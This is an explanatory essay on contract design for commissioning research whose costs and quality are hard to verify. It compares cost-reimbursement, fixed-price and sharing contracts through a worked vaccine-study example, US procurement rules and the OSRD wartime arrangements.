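# Contract design for commissioning research whose costs and outputs are hard to verify

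## What a research contract has to achieve

In a research contract, a buyer pays a contractor to find something out. The buyer may be a government, a foundation or a company, and the contractor a university, a firm, a charity or a single scholar. These contracts are harder to write than contracts for desks or road repairs because neither side can say exactly what the product will be when they sign. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for purchases by US agencies, used to describe this difficulty. Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old text with its replacement, reproduces a passage on research whose methods "cannot be precisely described in advance" and whose chances of success and required effort are difficult to judge. Although the difficulty remains, the current text no longer includes that passage.

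Suppose a foundation wants to know why a vaccine protects some children and fails in others. A laboratory estimates that the study will cost £400,000. It would cost only £200,000 if the first hypothesis holds up, but could cost £800,000 if the team has to develop a new blood test and recruit a second group of children. Eighteen months later, the laboratory reports that no single cause explains the failures. That conclusion may be correct and the result of careful work, but a careless study that missed a findable cause could have reached it too, and the foundation employs nobody who can tell the difference.

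The foundation faces four different difficulties, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Four difficulties

Some research costs are unpredictable for both sides. Whether the study needs a new blood test depends on biology, and the laboratory knows no more about that than the foundation does. The contract therefore has no behaviour to correct and only has to settle who bears the risk. A foundation with two hundred projects can absorb an overrun that would close a small laboratory. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, assumes a similar difference in its basic model: the buyer is indifferent to risk and the contractor dislikes it, because the buyer is often richer or better diversified. Under that assumption, the two together do best when the contractor bears no risk, so if uncertain cost were the only difficulty,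 the buyer should pay whatever the research costs.

Hidden effort calls for nearly the opposite. Suppose the lead researcher could use stored samples from an earlier trial instead of collecting new ones, which would save £60,000 but take her a month of tedious negotiation with another university. If the foundation repays every cost, she gains nothing from that month, and the foundation never learns that the samples existed. Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when the contractor makes choices that affect what the buyer gets but that the buyer cannot see. The remedy is to let the contractor keep some of what it saves. In the Academy's model, a contractor that does not mind risk and has enough money to absorb losses should take the whole gain or loss from its work, because it then weighs its effort against the full benefit. For costs, that means a fixed price. But real laboratories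 do mind risk, and *Efficient Incentive Contracts* (Weitzman, 1980) takes this tension between incentives and risk as its central theme.

Now suppose the laboratory ran a pilot last year and knows that the study will cost it £250,000. A rival without a pilot would need £550,000, and the foundation cannot tell which kind of laboratory it is dealing with. This is adverse selection, in which the contractor knows something relevant before signing that the buyer does not. A fixed price that either laboratory would accept has to be at least £550,000, and at that price the laboratory with the pilot makes a profit of £300,000. Stronger incentives to economise do not solve this problem. The foundation needs a way to get the laboratory to reveal what it knows, and the obvious one is competition. McAfee and McMillan, in *Government procurement and international trade*, point out that a government which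 knew each firm's expected cost would not need sealed bids, since it could order directly from the cheapest supplier.

A buyer facing a single laboratory can offer it a choice of contracts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) describes the best-known version, which Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published in 1986. The firm announces the cost it expects, which determines its terms. A firm with the lowest possible cost chooses a fixed price, while firms with higher costs choose terms under which the buyer repays part of what they spend. American procurement officers have a cruder method. The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, the current text on research contracting, requires bidders to identify the technical uncertainties in the work and propose ways to resolve them. It also lists an unrealistically low cost estimate as something officers may need to consider.

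None of this helps the foundation judge the report that found no single cause. Even if it knew the exact cost and fully trusted the laboratory to be thrifty, it still could not tell whether the research was good. A fixed price, which addresses hidden effort, can even reduce quality, since the easiest way to save money may be to repeat fewer experiments. The Academy's paper on Tirole reports that when customers cannot see quality before they buy, and the firm's manager cares mainly about the present, strong incentives to cut cost produce low quality at low cost. A buyer who cares a great deal about quality should therefore weaken those incentives. They can stay strong if customers can see quality beforehand, because better quality then increases sales. A commissioned study looks more like the case where quality is unseen, and it is worse in one respect, because the foundation may never find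 out that the study was bad, whereas a diner eventually finds out that a restaurant was.

Another way to reward quality that can't be verified is to let the researcher own the result. The Academy's 2016 paper gives the example of a researcher hired to develop a technology that nobody can specify beforehand and whose quality nobody can prove afterwards. A salaried researcher gains nothing from a better result if the buyer owns it, but if she owns it herself, she can withhold it and bargain. Suppose the result is worth £1m to the buyer and £400,000 to the next-best user. With equal bargaining power they split the £600,000 difference, so she receives £700,000, and a better result would have brought her more. However, she may steer the work towards what other users want, because a good outside offer improves her bargaining position. This arrangement suits a technology but is much less useful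 for the vaccine study, whose value to the foundation lies in everyone being able to read it.

### Acceptance, risk and rent

A contract can work only if the contractor signs it, so the contractor must expect to be at least as well off with it as without it. Economists usually call this acceptance condition the participation constraint. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare express it as an inequality: the expected benefit of the pay, minus the cost of the effort, must be at least as large as what the contractor could get elsewhere. Because the condition concerns the expected benefit, a contractor may rationally sign a contract that will sometimes lose it money.

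A contractor will want extra payment for bearing risk, however. Compare a certain profit of £40,000 with a coin toss between a profit of £140,000 and a loss of £60,000. The average is the same, but most small laboratories would take the certain sum. The risk premium is the extra expected payment that would make the laboratory indifferent between the two. The standard approximation, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses in its 2016 paper, is ½ × r × variance, where r measures how strongly the contractor dislikes risk and the variance measures how widely its income swings. Doubling the size of the swings quadruples the variance and therefore the premium.

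Limited liability means that nobody can make the contractor lose more than a certain amount. Suppose that the vaccine laboratory has reserves of £100,000 and has agreed to a fixed price of £440,000. If the study turns out to cost £800,000, the laboratory can cover only £100,000 of the £360,000 loss before it runs out of money. The foundation must then either pay the remaining £260,000 or go without its answer, so it bears most of the risk that the contract assigned to the laboratory. Limited liability also rules out some contracts that would otherwise work, such as those that secure effort by threatening a ruinous penalty for results that diligent work would almost never produce.

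Information rent is the extra profit that a contractor keeps because of what only it knows, such as the £300,000 that went to the laboratory with the pilot. In the accounts, a rent looks the same as a risk premium, since both appear as pay in excess of cost. But a risk premium compensates the contractor for bearing risk, and no contractor will sign without it. A buyer who refuses to pay a rent may still get the research if the contractor's costs are low. If they are not, the contractor will turn down the contract, and the buyer cannot know beforehand which will happen.

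### What a payment can depend on

A fact is verifiable only if an outsider, such as a court or an auditor, could establish it. A buyer can often observe things that are not verifiable. Suppose the foundation's scientific adviser visits the laboratory and notices that the team labels its samples carelessly. The team knows that she noticed, but neither side could prove it a year later, so a clause that docked pay for carelessness would be worth little. Payment formulas have to be based on verifiable facts, but other decisions do not. The foundation could properly end the team's funding next year because of what the adviser saw, even though it could not cut this year's fee.

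A similar distinction applies to costs, which can be uncertain, unverifiable or both. The cost of genetic sequencing is uncertain but verifiable, because nobody knows before the study starts how many samples the laboratory will send out, but the invoices will show the number afterwards. A senior researcher who works on three projects at once may know in advance exactly how much of her week the vaccine study will take, yet an auditor may have no way to check her timesheet. Uncertainty raises the question of who should bear the risk, while unverifiability means that the buyer may pay for something other than the research. *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies* (Bougheas and Worrall, 2001) models a firm that inflates its costs to raise its reimbursement, which it would have no reason to do under a fixed price.

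### One formula for three kinds of contract

A single line covers the main ways of paying for cost:

payment = A + (1 − s) × cost

A is a sum that the parties fix when they sign, and s, the contractor's share, is the fraction of each extra pound of cost that the contractor bears. Weitzman describes the same schedule as a fixed fee plus some proportion of the audited cost. Subtracting the cost from the payment leaves the contractor a profit of A − s × cost, so each extra pound it spends reduces its profit by s pounds.

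When s = 0, the buyer reimburses the whole cost and pays A as a fee on top. When s = 1, the buyer pays a fixed price of A, whatever the cost. When s is between 0 and 1, the parties share the cost. Sharing contracts usually specify a target cost, a target fee and a rule for splitting any deviation from the target cost. This is the same formula, with A equal to the target fee plus s times the target cost.

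This table uses the vaccine study to show the differences. In each row, A is set so that the laboratory earns £40,000 if the study costs the estimated £400,000.

| Contract | A | Profit if cost is £200,000 | Profit if cost is £400,000 | Profit if cost is £800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost reimbursement (s = 0) | £40,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Equal sharing (s = 0.5) | £240,000 | £140,000 | £40,000 | −£160,000 |
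| Fixed price (s = 1) | £440,000 | £240,000 | £40,000 | −£360,000 |

The choice of the share s in the formula has to serve several purposes. McAfee and McMillan (1986), in *Bidding for Contracts*, derive the best linear contract when several firms bid, and find that it has to trade off the winner's incentive to limit cost against both risk sharing and the strength of competition among the bidders. When quality can't be verified, the choice of s must also take account of its effect on quality. Changing the fixed payment A moves money between the parties and can secure acceptance, but it does not change what the contractor gains from saving a pound. Buyers of research therefore add audits, stages and judges to the formula instead of relying on the choice of s alone.

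### Contracts, grants and prizes

American rules separate contracts from grants by purpose. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, an agency must use a contract only when it is mainly acquiring something for the government's own direct benefit or use, and should use a grant or cooperative agreement when it mainly wants to support research for another public purpose. (The text is an interim one; Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes how the FAR Council is turning such texts into formal rules.)

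The event that releases the money matters more for incentives. Under a contract, the funder pays when the contractor performs the agreed work, either by incurring allowable costs or by delivering what it promised. With a grant, the decisive event comes earlier, when the funder chooses a proposal. The money may arrive in instalments, but the grantee typically owes honest work and a report, not a particular finding. A prize pays for an achievement, whoever produces it and whatever it cost, and pays nothing for a good attempt that failed.

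A contract's label does not determine s. Like cost reimbursement, a grant that repays documented spending gives the grantee no incentive to economise. But if the grant is a lump sum and the grantee need not return what is left, the grantee keeps every pound it saves.

### An illustrative project

Later sections compare contracts on one small project. It is invented, and its figures describe no real study. Amounts are in millions of pounds.

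- With no effort to economise, the expected cost is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance is therefore 0.09.
- The contractor can lower the expected cost by an amount x. Doing so costs it x²/0.4 in unpaid effort, which appears in no accounts and which the buyer cannot see.
- Bearing a share s of the risk costs the contractor 2.5 × s² × 0.09. This is the standard approximation for the risk premium with r = 5, given that the contractor's profit varies by s pounds for every pound that cost varies.
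- The contractor's alternative is worth zero.
- An auditor can verify the project's costs.

In the effort term, each further saving is harder than the last. Saving the first £100,000 takes effort worth £25,000 to the contractor, and saving a second £100,000 takes another £75,000 worth. The risk term also rises faster than the contractor's share, so halving that share cuts its risk burden to a quarter.

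Put together, the acceptance condition for this project is

A − s × (1.0 − x) − x²/0.4 − 2.5 × s² × 0.09 ≥ 0

and the buyer expects to pay A + (1 − s) × (1.0 − x). The buyer chooses A and s. The contractor, once it has signed, chooses x.

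## Cost-based contracts

A cost-based contract sets the contractor's share, s, at zero, so the buyer pays for any overrun. A common version, the cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, adds a fee that the parties settle when they sign. *Part 16*, the chapter on contract types in the American rules before their recent rewrite, gives the contractor "minimal responsibility" for costs under such a contract.

### From signing to closing

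Suppose a buyer hires a university laboratory for the illustrative project, and they agree on an estimated cost of £1.0m and a fee of £80,000. The buyer uses the estimate to decide how much money to set aside, not to fix the price. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, the estimate is also a ceiling, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk unless the buyer's contracting officer approves. The fee stays at £80,000 whether the work costs £900,000 or £1.2m, and it can be renegotiated only if the work itself changes.

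The contract must also define which costs are allowable. Broadly, a cost is allowable if it is reasonable in amount, belongs to the project and is not excluded by the contract or the buyer's rules. American rules exclude alcohol, entertainment and lobbying, for example. A reasonable cost may belong only partly to the project. If the laboratory buys a £60,000 microscope and uses it half the time for another client, the project should be charged only £30,000. Overheads such as heating and the finance office serve many projects, so contractors usually charge them as a percentage of a direct cost, such as salaries.

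The laboratory then regularly invoices the buyer for what it has spent, and the buyer repays this along with part of the fee. Suppose that after spending £750,000 the laboratory realises it will need £1.15m in all. The contract normally obliges it to warn the buyer before the money runs out. If the buyer raises the ceiling, it will pay £1.15m plus the £80,000 fee. If the buyer refuses, the laboratory may stop without breaking the contract, because it promised only its best efforts within the estimate, not a result.

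The buyer may withhold some money until the laboratory delivers its report and final invoice. In American cost contracts without a fee, this reserve can normally reach $100,000, though contracting officers may lower the limit to $10,000 for a nonprofit. An auditor may also check the accounts. The buyer reimburses allowed costs in full, but the laboratory must pay any costs the auditor disallows. If the auditor disallows £12,000, for example, the laboratory is left with £68,000 of its £80,000 fee.

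The ceiling protects the buyer less than it seems to. Suppose the finished research would be worth £1.5m to the buyer, and after spending £1.0m the laboratory reports that it needs another £700,000. The buyer would not have started the project at £1.7m. But the £1.0m is already spent, and paying £700,000 for something worth £1.5m is better than stopping with nothing. A laboratory that foresees this has less reason to stay under the ceiling.

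### Completion and term

A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract can require either an end product or a quantity of work. The first type, called the completion form, states a definite goal and names the product, which for research may be a final report that accomplishes the goal. The contractor normally must deliver the product, within the estimated cost if possible, to earn the whole fee. If the work costs more than estimated, the buyer may pay the extra costs without raising the fee.

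In the term form, the contract describes the subject broadly and the contractor supplies, say, four researchers for eighteen months. If the buyer considers their performance satisfactory, it pays the fee at the end of the period. Any renewal counts as a new purchase with a new fee.

The wording of the goal matters a great deal in the completion form. If the goal in the vaccine contract is to find "the cause" of the failures and no single cause exists, the laboratory may have worked well and still have a doubtful claim to its full fee. A goal of testing three named hypotheses avoids that problem. The term form also avoids it, and suits a buyer who can't judge the research but can check how many researchers are working on it. However, that buyer could pay for eighteen months in which the researchers show up but do little useful work.

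The completion form also gives a laboratory a mild reason to finish if other clients are waiting, because an overrun ties up staff who could be earning a second fee. A laboratory with no other work has a reason to let the project run over, because the client keeps paying its salaries.

### Why contractors accept

With s at zero, the risk term in the acceptance condition disappears, because the contractor's profit no longer varies with cost. Even the vaccine laboratory, with its small reserves, can sign safely. Because it invoices regularly, it also doesn't need to borrow to pay salaries. For the same reason, American guidance on profit allows more to contractors that bear more cost risk, and it places the cost-plus-fixed-fee contract for a level of effort at the bottom of the scale.

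The buyer can also save on information rent. The laboratory with the pilot, which would have kept £300,000 under a fixed price, now bills its actual cost of £250,000 plus its fee. But the buyer saves this money only if it picks that laboratory, and the bidders' estimates don't reliably identify it. A laboratory that estimates low and spends high is still reimbursed, so it loses little by giving a low estimate.

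Some of the researchers who most need protection from risk can't use these contracts. The *FAR Overhaul* allows cost reimbursement only if the contractor's accounting system can separate the contract's costs from its other costs. A three-person group that keeps its accounts in one spreadsheet might not meet that requirement, even if it couldn't absorb a loss.

### The illustrative project at s = 0

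For the illustrative project, the contractor's net gain is now

A − x²/0.4

where x is the amount by which it lowers the expected cost. Saving money adds nothing to this expression and the effort subtracts from it, so the contractor chooses x = 0. Its alternative is worth zero, which means that it will accept A = 0, and the buyer expects to pay £1.0m. A fee of £80,000 would raise the expected outlay to £1.08m without changing x. The buyer also bears all the uncertainty.

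If the buyer could watch the contractor's effort and pay for it directly, it would ask for savings up to the point where saving one more pound took a pound's worth of effort. Saving the next pound takes £5x of effort, so that point is x = 0.2. The cost would fall to £800,000 and the buyer would pay £100,000 for the effort. The total of £900,000 is £100,000 less than under cost reimbursement. No contract can achieve this total while effort stays hidden, so a buyer could recover less than £100,000 by choosing a different contract.

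The model understates one drawback of cost reimbursement, though, because it assumes that the contractor doesn't care how much it spends, whereas laboratories often like spending. Suppose the project needs thirty runs on a specialised machine. An outside facility would do them for £40,000, but the laboratory could buy its own machine for £150,000, and having it afterwards would be worth £80,000 to the laboratory. If the contract lets the laboratory keep the machine, the laboratory gains £80,000 by buying it, which costs the buyer of the research an extra £110,000. An auditor may find it hard to object, because the machine is useful to the project.

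Hiring staff or prolonging the work can have the same effect, even if every invoice is accurate. A group leader who hires two more researchers gets more done, gains standing in her department and has a trained team ready for the next contract. A longer investigation may also make the laboratory the obvious candidate for any follow-up study.

### A fee that grows with cost

Under a cost-plus-percentage contract, the fee is a share of what the contractor actually spends. The table compares an 8 per cent fee with a fixed fee of £80,000, which are equal if the project costs what the parties expected.

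| Contract | Fee if cost is £0.8m | Fee if cost is £1.0m | Fee if cost is £1.3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | £80,000 | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| 8 per cent of actual cost | £64,000 | £80,000 | £104,000 |

With the percentage added, the buyer pays £1.08 for every pound the contractor spends, so s is −0.08 and the contractor loses 8p of profit for every pound it saves. If the lead researcher in the vaccine study saved £60,000 by using stored samples, her laboratory would lose £4,800 of profit.

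The extra fees in the table are small compared with the cost of the project. The larger danger is that the contractor will change its behaviour and push the cost up. Wasting money is much easier than saving it. Choosing the more expensive of two suppliers takes no effort, and then only the ceiling and the auditor limit the cost. If raising costs took as much effort as cutting them, the contractor in the illustrative project would raise the cost by only £16,000, the point at which another pound of spending takes 8p worth of effort.

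Federal law bans these contracts for this reason. In *Muschany v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court explained that the ban guards against contractors who already have a binding promise of repayment and pay liberally for supplies because higher costs increase their fee. The ban also covers subcontracts, unless the main contractor has a firm fixed price. This exception makes sense because a main contractor on a fixed price pays for its subcontractor's extravagance itself, whereas one on cost reimbursement passes the expense to the government.

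A fixed fee can still be set as a percentage of the estimated cost. Federal statutes cap the fee at 15 per cent of that estimate for experimental, developmental or research work and at 10 per cent for most other cost-plus-fixed-fee work. On a research project estimated at £1.0m, the cap would be £150,000, and an overrun would not raise it. A contractor that inflates the estimate to £1.2m raises the cap to £180,000, but it must do this before signing, while the buyer can still question the figures or go elsewhere. After signing, the contractor gains more by persuading the buyer that extra work is a change to the project than by admitting to an overrun, because a change can reopen the fee and an overrun can't.

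### American rules after the rewriting

The FAR rewrite began in 2025 with interim texts, which virtually all federal agencies have adopted, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul*. In April 2026, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026), which makes fixed prices the default. The order states that cost-reimbursement contracts provide "little incentive to control costs" and puts fiscal year 2024 spending on cost-reimbursement consulting contracts alone at about $120 billion.

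Research is largely exempt from the preference for fixed-price contracts. The White House names it as a suitable use of cost reimbursement, though still an exception to the general rule. Other contracts without a fixed price now need approval from the agency's head if they are worth at least $10 million at most agencies, or $100 million at the Department of Defense. National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) dates the change to 15 July 2026 and lists research among the exceptions. The order exempts research from the approval but still requires a written justification to the agency's head. The *FAR Overhaul*, which puts the order into practice, removes that requirement for research as well.

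To buy research on a cost basis, a contracting officer must show either that the agency cannot define its requirements well enough for a fixed price or that the uncertainties are too great for an accurate cost estimate. Someone at least one level above the officer must approve the plan, and the agency must appoint a representative to monitor performance and costs. The officer must also record why a fixed price would not work and how the agency will try to use fixed prices the next time it buys the same thing.

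The rules discourage using cost reimbursement for long after experience has made costs easier to predict. For the same reason, DoD's own version of the rules generally forbids cost reimbursement for the production of major weapon systems, since at least one has already been built by the time production starts.

Agencies can also repay costs without a fee, or repay only an agreed share. If the government covers 80 per cent of a £1.0m project, the contractor has to find £200,000 elsewhere. It will sign only if the results, or the standing it gains from producing them, are worth at least that much to it. It does gain from economising, since it bears 20 per cent of the costs (s is 0.2).

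The FAR Council published a proposed rule on contract types and research contracting in September 2026 and is taking comments until 19 October, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul*. The ban on percentage fees and the caps on fixed fees come from statutes, so only Congress can change them.

### Wartime research without profit or loss

The United States used cost reimbursement for research on a large scale during the Second World War. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush directed from 1941, contracted with universities and companies for work on radar, the proximity fuze, penicillin and much else, rather than building a large system of government laboratories. Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, described the arrangements in *Organizing Scientific Research for War* (1948).

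The governing principle was that a contractor should neither profit nor lose, so both A and s are zero in the formula. This suited universities, which had little money to risk and could hardly have quoted a price for a kind of radar that did not exist yet. OSRD also avoided arguing over profits during the war.

A promise that nobody would lose money had to cover overheads too, and few universities could have calculated how much an extra physicist added to heating and administration costs. OSRD used standard rates, set as a percentage of the wage bill and higher for companies than for universities. This saved time but brought back some of the trouble with percentage fees. If the standard rate is 40 per cent and each extra pound of salary adds 25p of overhead, a university gains 15p for every pound it adds to the payroll, even though the contract includes no profit. A university whose true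 overhead is higher than the standard rate loses money on each new employee.

The contractor formally owed research on a stated problem and a report of its findings. Many projects also produced working equipment, but a contractor that investigated a device and honestly reported that it would not work had fulfilled the contract. The general wording was also useful in wartime because a laboratory could follow an unexpected result without first negotiating a new contract.

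### Do researchers need a reason to save?

The best defence of cost reimbursement is that researchers have motives of their own. They want to solve the problem, impress their colleagues with the solution, and have the buyer fund them again. If those motives are strong enough, the missing financial incentive may not matter much.

Suppose the lead researcher in the illustrative project cares about the buyer's money as if she kept 20p of every pound she saved. She then chooses x = 0.04, and the expected cost falls to £960,000 without any risk premium. But if she also values larger staffs and better equipment at 30p for each extra pound of spending, the expected cost rises to £1.02m. The defence therefore depends on which motives a researcher has, as well as how strong they are.

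Curiosity and concern for reputation mostly motivate researchers to get results rather than to save money. Other scientists read a laboratory's papers but don't see its invoices, and a researcher isn't made a professor for finishing under budget. The prospect of renewal can encourage thrift, because the buyer sees the bills. But if the buyer responds to savings by cutting the next budget, the laboratory has a reason to spend everything.

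A firm ceiling makes the defence much stronger. Suppose the laboratory knows it will get £1.0m and no more, and each additional experiment costs £10,000. The £60,000 it could save by using stored samples would pay for six more experiments, so a curious researcher has a good reason to spend a tedious month negotiating for the samples. The buyer still pays £1.0m but gets more research, which a foundation that wants answers may prefer to a refund. The argument fails if the researcher expects the buyer to raise the ceiling, or if the extra experiments serve her interests and not the buyer's.

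Cost reimbursement also leaves a conscientious researcher free to do careful work, because repeating a doubtful experiment costs her laboratory nothing. This matters most when the buyer can't judge quality. But cost reimbursement gives a careless researcher no financial reason to repeat the experiment. Some buyers add an award fee based on their judgement of the work, but that helps only if they can judge it.

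The wartime record partly supports the defence. OSRD's contractors produced remarkable work for no profit. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat's *America, Jump-Started* (2023) also found that the places and technologies that received more OSRD research kept producing more patents for decades after the war. But their comparison measures the effect of the research money, and we can learn little from it about the form of contract, because no similar group of laboratories did the same work for a fixed price. The contractors were also motivated by winning the war, and most buyers can't count on so strong a motive.

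OSRD also had the advantage of being run by leading scientists, who often knew the people they were hiring and could pick researchers who would work hard without a financial reason to. Open competition makes that kind of selection harder to defend. The proposed American rule would remove language favouring a limited pool of established research organisations, partly because, as ExecutiveGov reports, that preference may conflict with full and open competition. A foundation new to a field has the more basic problem of not yet knowing whom to trust.

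## Fixed-price contracts

A fixed-price contract sets the contractor's share, s, at one. The buyer pays the agreed sum whatever the work costs, so the contractor keeps any savings and bears any overrun. In the vaccine study, a month spent negotiating for stored samples earns the laboratory nothing under cost reimbursement but adds £60,000 to its profit under a fixed price. The lead researcher will therefore negotiate unless avoiding the tedium is worth more than £60,000 to her.

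Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer knows the price in advance and, in principle, never has to check the contractor's costs. American agencies often check them anyway. Holland & Knight's *Fixed Price, First Choice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that federal contractors may still have to submit detailed cost proposals before they get a fixed price. When only one firm is bidding, an agency has few other ways to tell whether the price is reasonable.

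### What the price has to cover

The contractor will accept a fixed price only if it covers the expected cost, the unpaid effort of keeping that cost down and a premium for the risk. In the illustrative project, the contractor's net gain is

A − (1.0 − x) − x²/0.4 − 2.5 × 0.09

Saving the next pound takes £5x of effort, and the contractor now keeps the whole pound. It therefore chooses x = 0.2, the same saving the buyer would ask for if it could observe the effort and pay for it directly. The expected cost falls by £200,000 to £800,000. The contractor also needs £100,000 to compensate it for the effort and £225,000 for bearing the risk, so the lowest price it will accept is £1.125m. The buyer therefore pays at least £125,000 more than the £1.0m it would have paid on average under cost reimbursement, even though the project is cheaper to carry out.

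The result depends on how uncertain the cost is. The table repeats the calculation for three standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of cost | Expected cost after savings | Effort | Risk premium | Lowest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | £800,000 | £100,000 | £25,000 | £925,000 |
| £200,000 | £800,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £1,000,000 |
| £300,000 | £800,000 | £100,000 | £225,000 | £1,125,000 |

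Fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts break even at a standard deviation of £200,000, where the risk premium equals the £100,000 of savings left after paying for the effort.

A buyer who has seen the original estimate may offer £1.0m and be surprised when the contractor refuses, especially if the buyer suspects that the work could be done for £800,000. The contractor is only just willing to sign at £1.125m, even though its expected accounting profit at that price is £325,000, or about 41 per cent of cost, and an outsider would probably conclude that the buyer had overpaid. If costs follow a normal distribution, the contractor will lose money at that price about one time in seven, even before counting its effort.

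The premium also depends on how much the contractor dislikes risk, which is measured by r. The illustrative contractor has an r of 5. A large firm with many projects might have an r of 2, which would cut the premium to £90,000 and the lowest price to £990,000, slightly less than the expected cost of reimbursement. A policy of buying research only at fixed prices therefore favours large contractors, whether or not they are better at research.

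The buyer can also reduce the uncertainty before signing. Suppose a pilot study would bring the standard deviation down from £300,000 to £100,000. The buyer could then switch from reimbursement to a fixed price and save £75,000, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for the pilot. But the buyer needs to see the results too, or the contractor will have an advantage in setting the price.

### When only the contractor knows its cost

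In a separate example, neither side minds risk and no effort can reduce the cost. The contractor knows whether the work will cost it £0.7m or £1.3m, but the buyer knows only that the two costs are equally likely.

In this example, the contractor knows whether its cost is £0.7m or £1.3m, but the buyer knows only that the two are equally likely. If the buyer offers £0.7m, the contractor refuses half the time. If the buyer offers £1.3m, the contractor always accepts, but a low-cost contractor keeps £0.6m as information rent. Offering the average cost, £1.0m, is worse for the buyer than offering £0.7m, because a high-cost contractor still refuses and a low-cost one collects £0.3m more than it needs. The contractor's private knowledge causes these refusals. If it knew no more about the cost than the buyer does, it would always accept £1.0m, even though the buyer would be just as uncertain.

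If the research is worth V to the buyer, in millions of pounds, the high price gives the buyer a gain of V − 1.3. The low price gives a gain of V − 0.7 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages ½ × (V − 0.7). The high price is better only if the research is worth more than £1.9m to the buyer.

Suppose the research is worth £1.6m to the buyer. The buyer's expected gain is £450,000 at the low price and £300,000 at the high price, so it offers the low price. Half the time, it then goes without research that would have cost £1.3m. Cost reimbursement would do better if an auditor could verify the cost, since the buyer would always get the research, pay £1.0m on average and gain £600,000 on average. This advantage shrinks when the outcome also depends on effort.

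Competition reduces the rent. If several laboratories, each equally likely to have the low or the high cost, bid for the work and the lowest bidder is paid the second-lowest bid, the average price is £1.15m with two bidders, £1.0m with three and about £890,000 with four. However, specialised research may attract only one or two qualified bidders, and bidding creates another difficulty when the laboratories themselves are unsure of the cost.

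### Bids that are too low

Suppose five laboratories estimate the cost of a study that would cost any of them £1.0m. Their estimates are £0.8m, £0.9m, £1.0m, £1.1m and £1.2m, and each adds 5 per cent for profit. The laboratory with the lowest estimate wins the contract at £840,000 and loses £160,000 on it. The average estimate was correct, but the contract went to the most optimistic bidder, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Experienced bidders raise their bids to allow for it, but a laboratory bidding on an unfamiliar kind of study may not know how much to add. Estimates will vary more widely for more novel research, so the winning estimate is likely to be further below the true cost.

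A firm may deliberately understate its costs to win a competition because it expects to renegotiate once they rise (Besser 2025, *Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis by an Air Force contracting officer). By then the buyer may have lost a year and turned away the other bidders.

Laboratories with little to lose can also bid low. Suppose a study is equally likely to cost £0.6m or £1.4m, and two bidders care only about their average profit. A laboratory with ample reserves needs a price of £1.0m. A laboratory with reserves of £100,000 can accept £0.7m, because it gains £100,000 if the cost is low and can lose only its reserves if the cost is high. If the cost is high, it runs out of money with £600,000 of work still to pay for. If the buyer always covers that shortfall, the buyer pays £1.0m on average, the same price the laboratory with ample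 reserves needed. A laboratory that expects a rescue also has little reason to economise once the cost is clearly going to be high.

The buyer can check bidders' finances, or require a bank or insurer to guarantee the work, but either precaution shuts out small research groups. The buyer can also threaten never to rescue a contractor, but if finishing the research is worth the extra money, this threat is no more believable than a cost ceiling.

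### Savings that reduce quality

A contractor in difficulty can do worse work instead of defaulting, and a contractor making a comfortable profit has the same incentive. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modelled this in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). In the model, whoever runs a service can look for ways to cut its cost and to improve its quality, but some cost cuts damage quality in ways that no contract can specify. A private contractor keeps the savings and ignores the damage, so it cuts too much. A public employee gains less from cutting costs and does less damage, but also has little reason to look for improvements. Their main example is the private prison, where a contractor can save money by hiring less experienced guards and the contract cannot fully specify how safe the inmates should be.

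Researchers can make many savings of this kind. The vaccine laboratory could repeat each experiment twice instead of four times, stop checking its samples for contamination, or give the statistical analysis to a student. The foundation could require four repetitions in the contract, but it could hardly specify how much thought the researchers should give to an odd result.

In the illustrative project, with a standard deviation of £100,000, the fixed price was £75,000 cheaper than cost reimbursement and led the contractor to save £200,000. If each pound saved reduces the value of the research by more than 37.5p, the lost quality outweighs the lower price.

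In *Federal Procurement*, a consultant's case for fixed prices, Umberger (2025) argues that they improve quality because the contractor has to redo unsatisfactory work at its own expense. This is true when the buyer notices the faults, but Umberger also complains that agencies often confirm that a contractor has delivered something, pay the invoice and move on. A buyer that does this with research will get very little rework from its contractors.

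A fixed price may also leave the buyer knowing less about how the work is going. Under cost reimbursement, the two sides have to talk regularly about what the contractor is spending. Besser cites a 1996 comparison in which teams on cost-plus contracts reported more collaboration and better performance than teams on fixed prices. This is weak evidence, since the teams were reporting on themselves and may have been doing different kinds of work. The mechanism is still plausible, because a contractor losing money on a fixed price has good reason to keep quiet about it until it needs help.

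### A fixed price for hours

American rules include the firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort contract, in which the buyer pays a fixed sum for an agreed amount of work rather than for a result. A foundation might pay £300,000 for 3,000 hours of research on vaccine failure. The term form of a cost-based contract also buys an agreed amount of work, but its price isn't fixed.

If the laboratory's staff cost it £90 an hour, it makes £30,000. If it lowers the average hourly cost to £70 by replacing some senior researchers with junior ones, it makes £90,000. It earns nothing extra by solving the problem early, because it still owes the remaining hours. The laboratory therefore has a full incentive to cut the cost of each hour, but no financial incentive to make the hours productive. Naming the researchers in the contract prevents the crudest of these savings.

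Paying a small research group for its time can still be sensible. The group bears almost none of the risk that the problem will turn out to be hard, so it needs little or no risk premium. The buyer has to check hours, which is simpler than checking every category of cost. The group also has no reason to claim an answer it hasn't found, because it is paid for its time either way.

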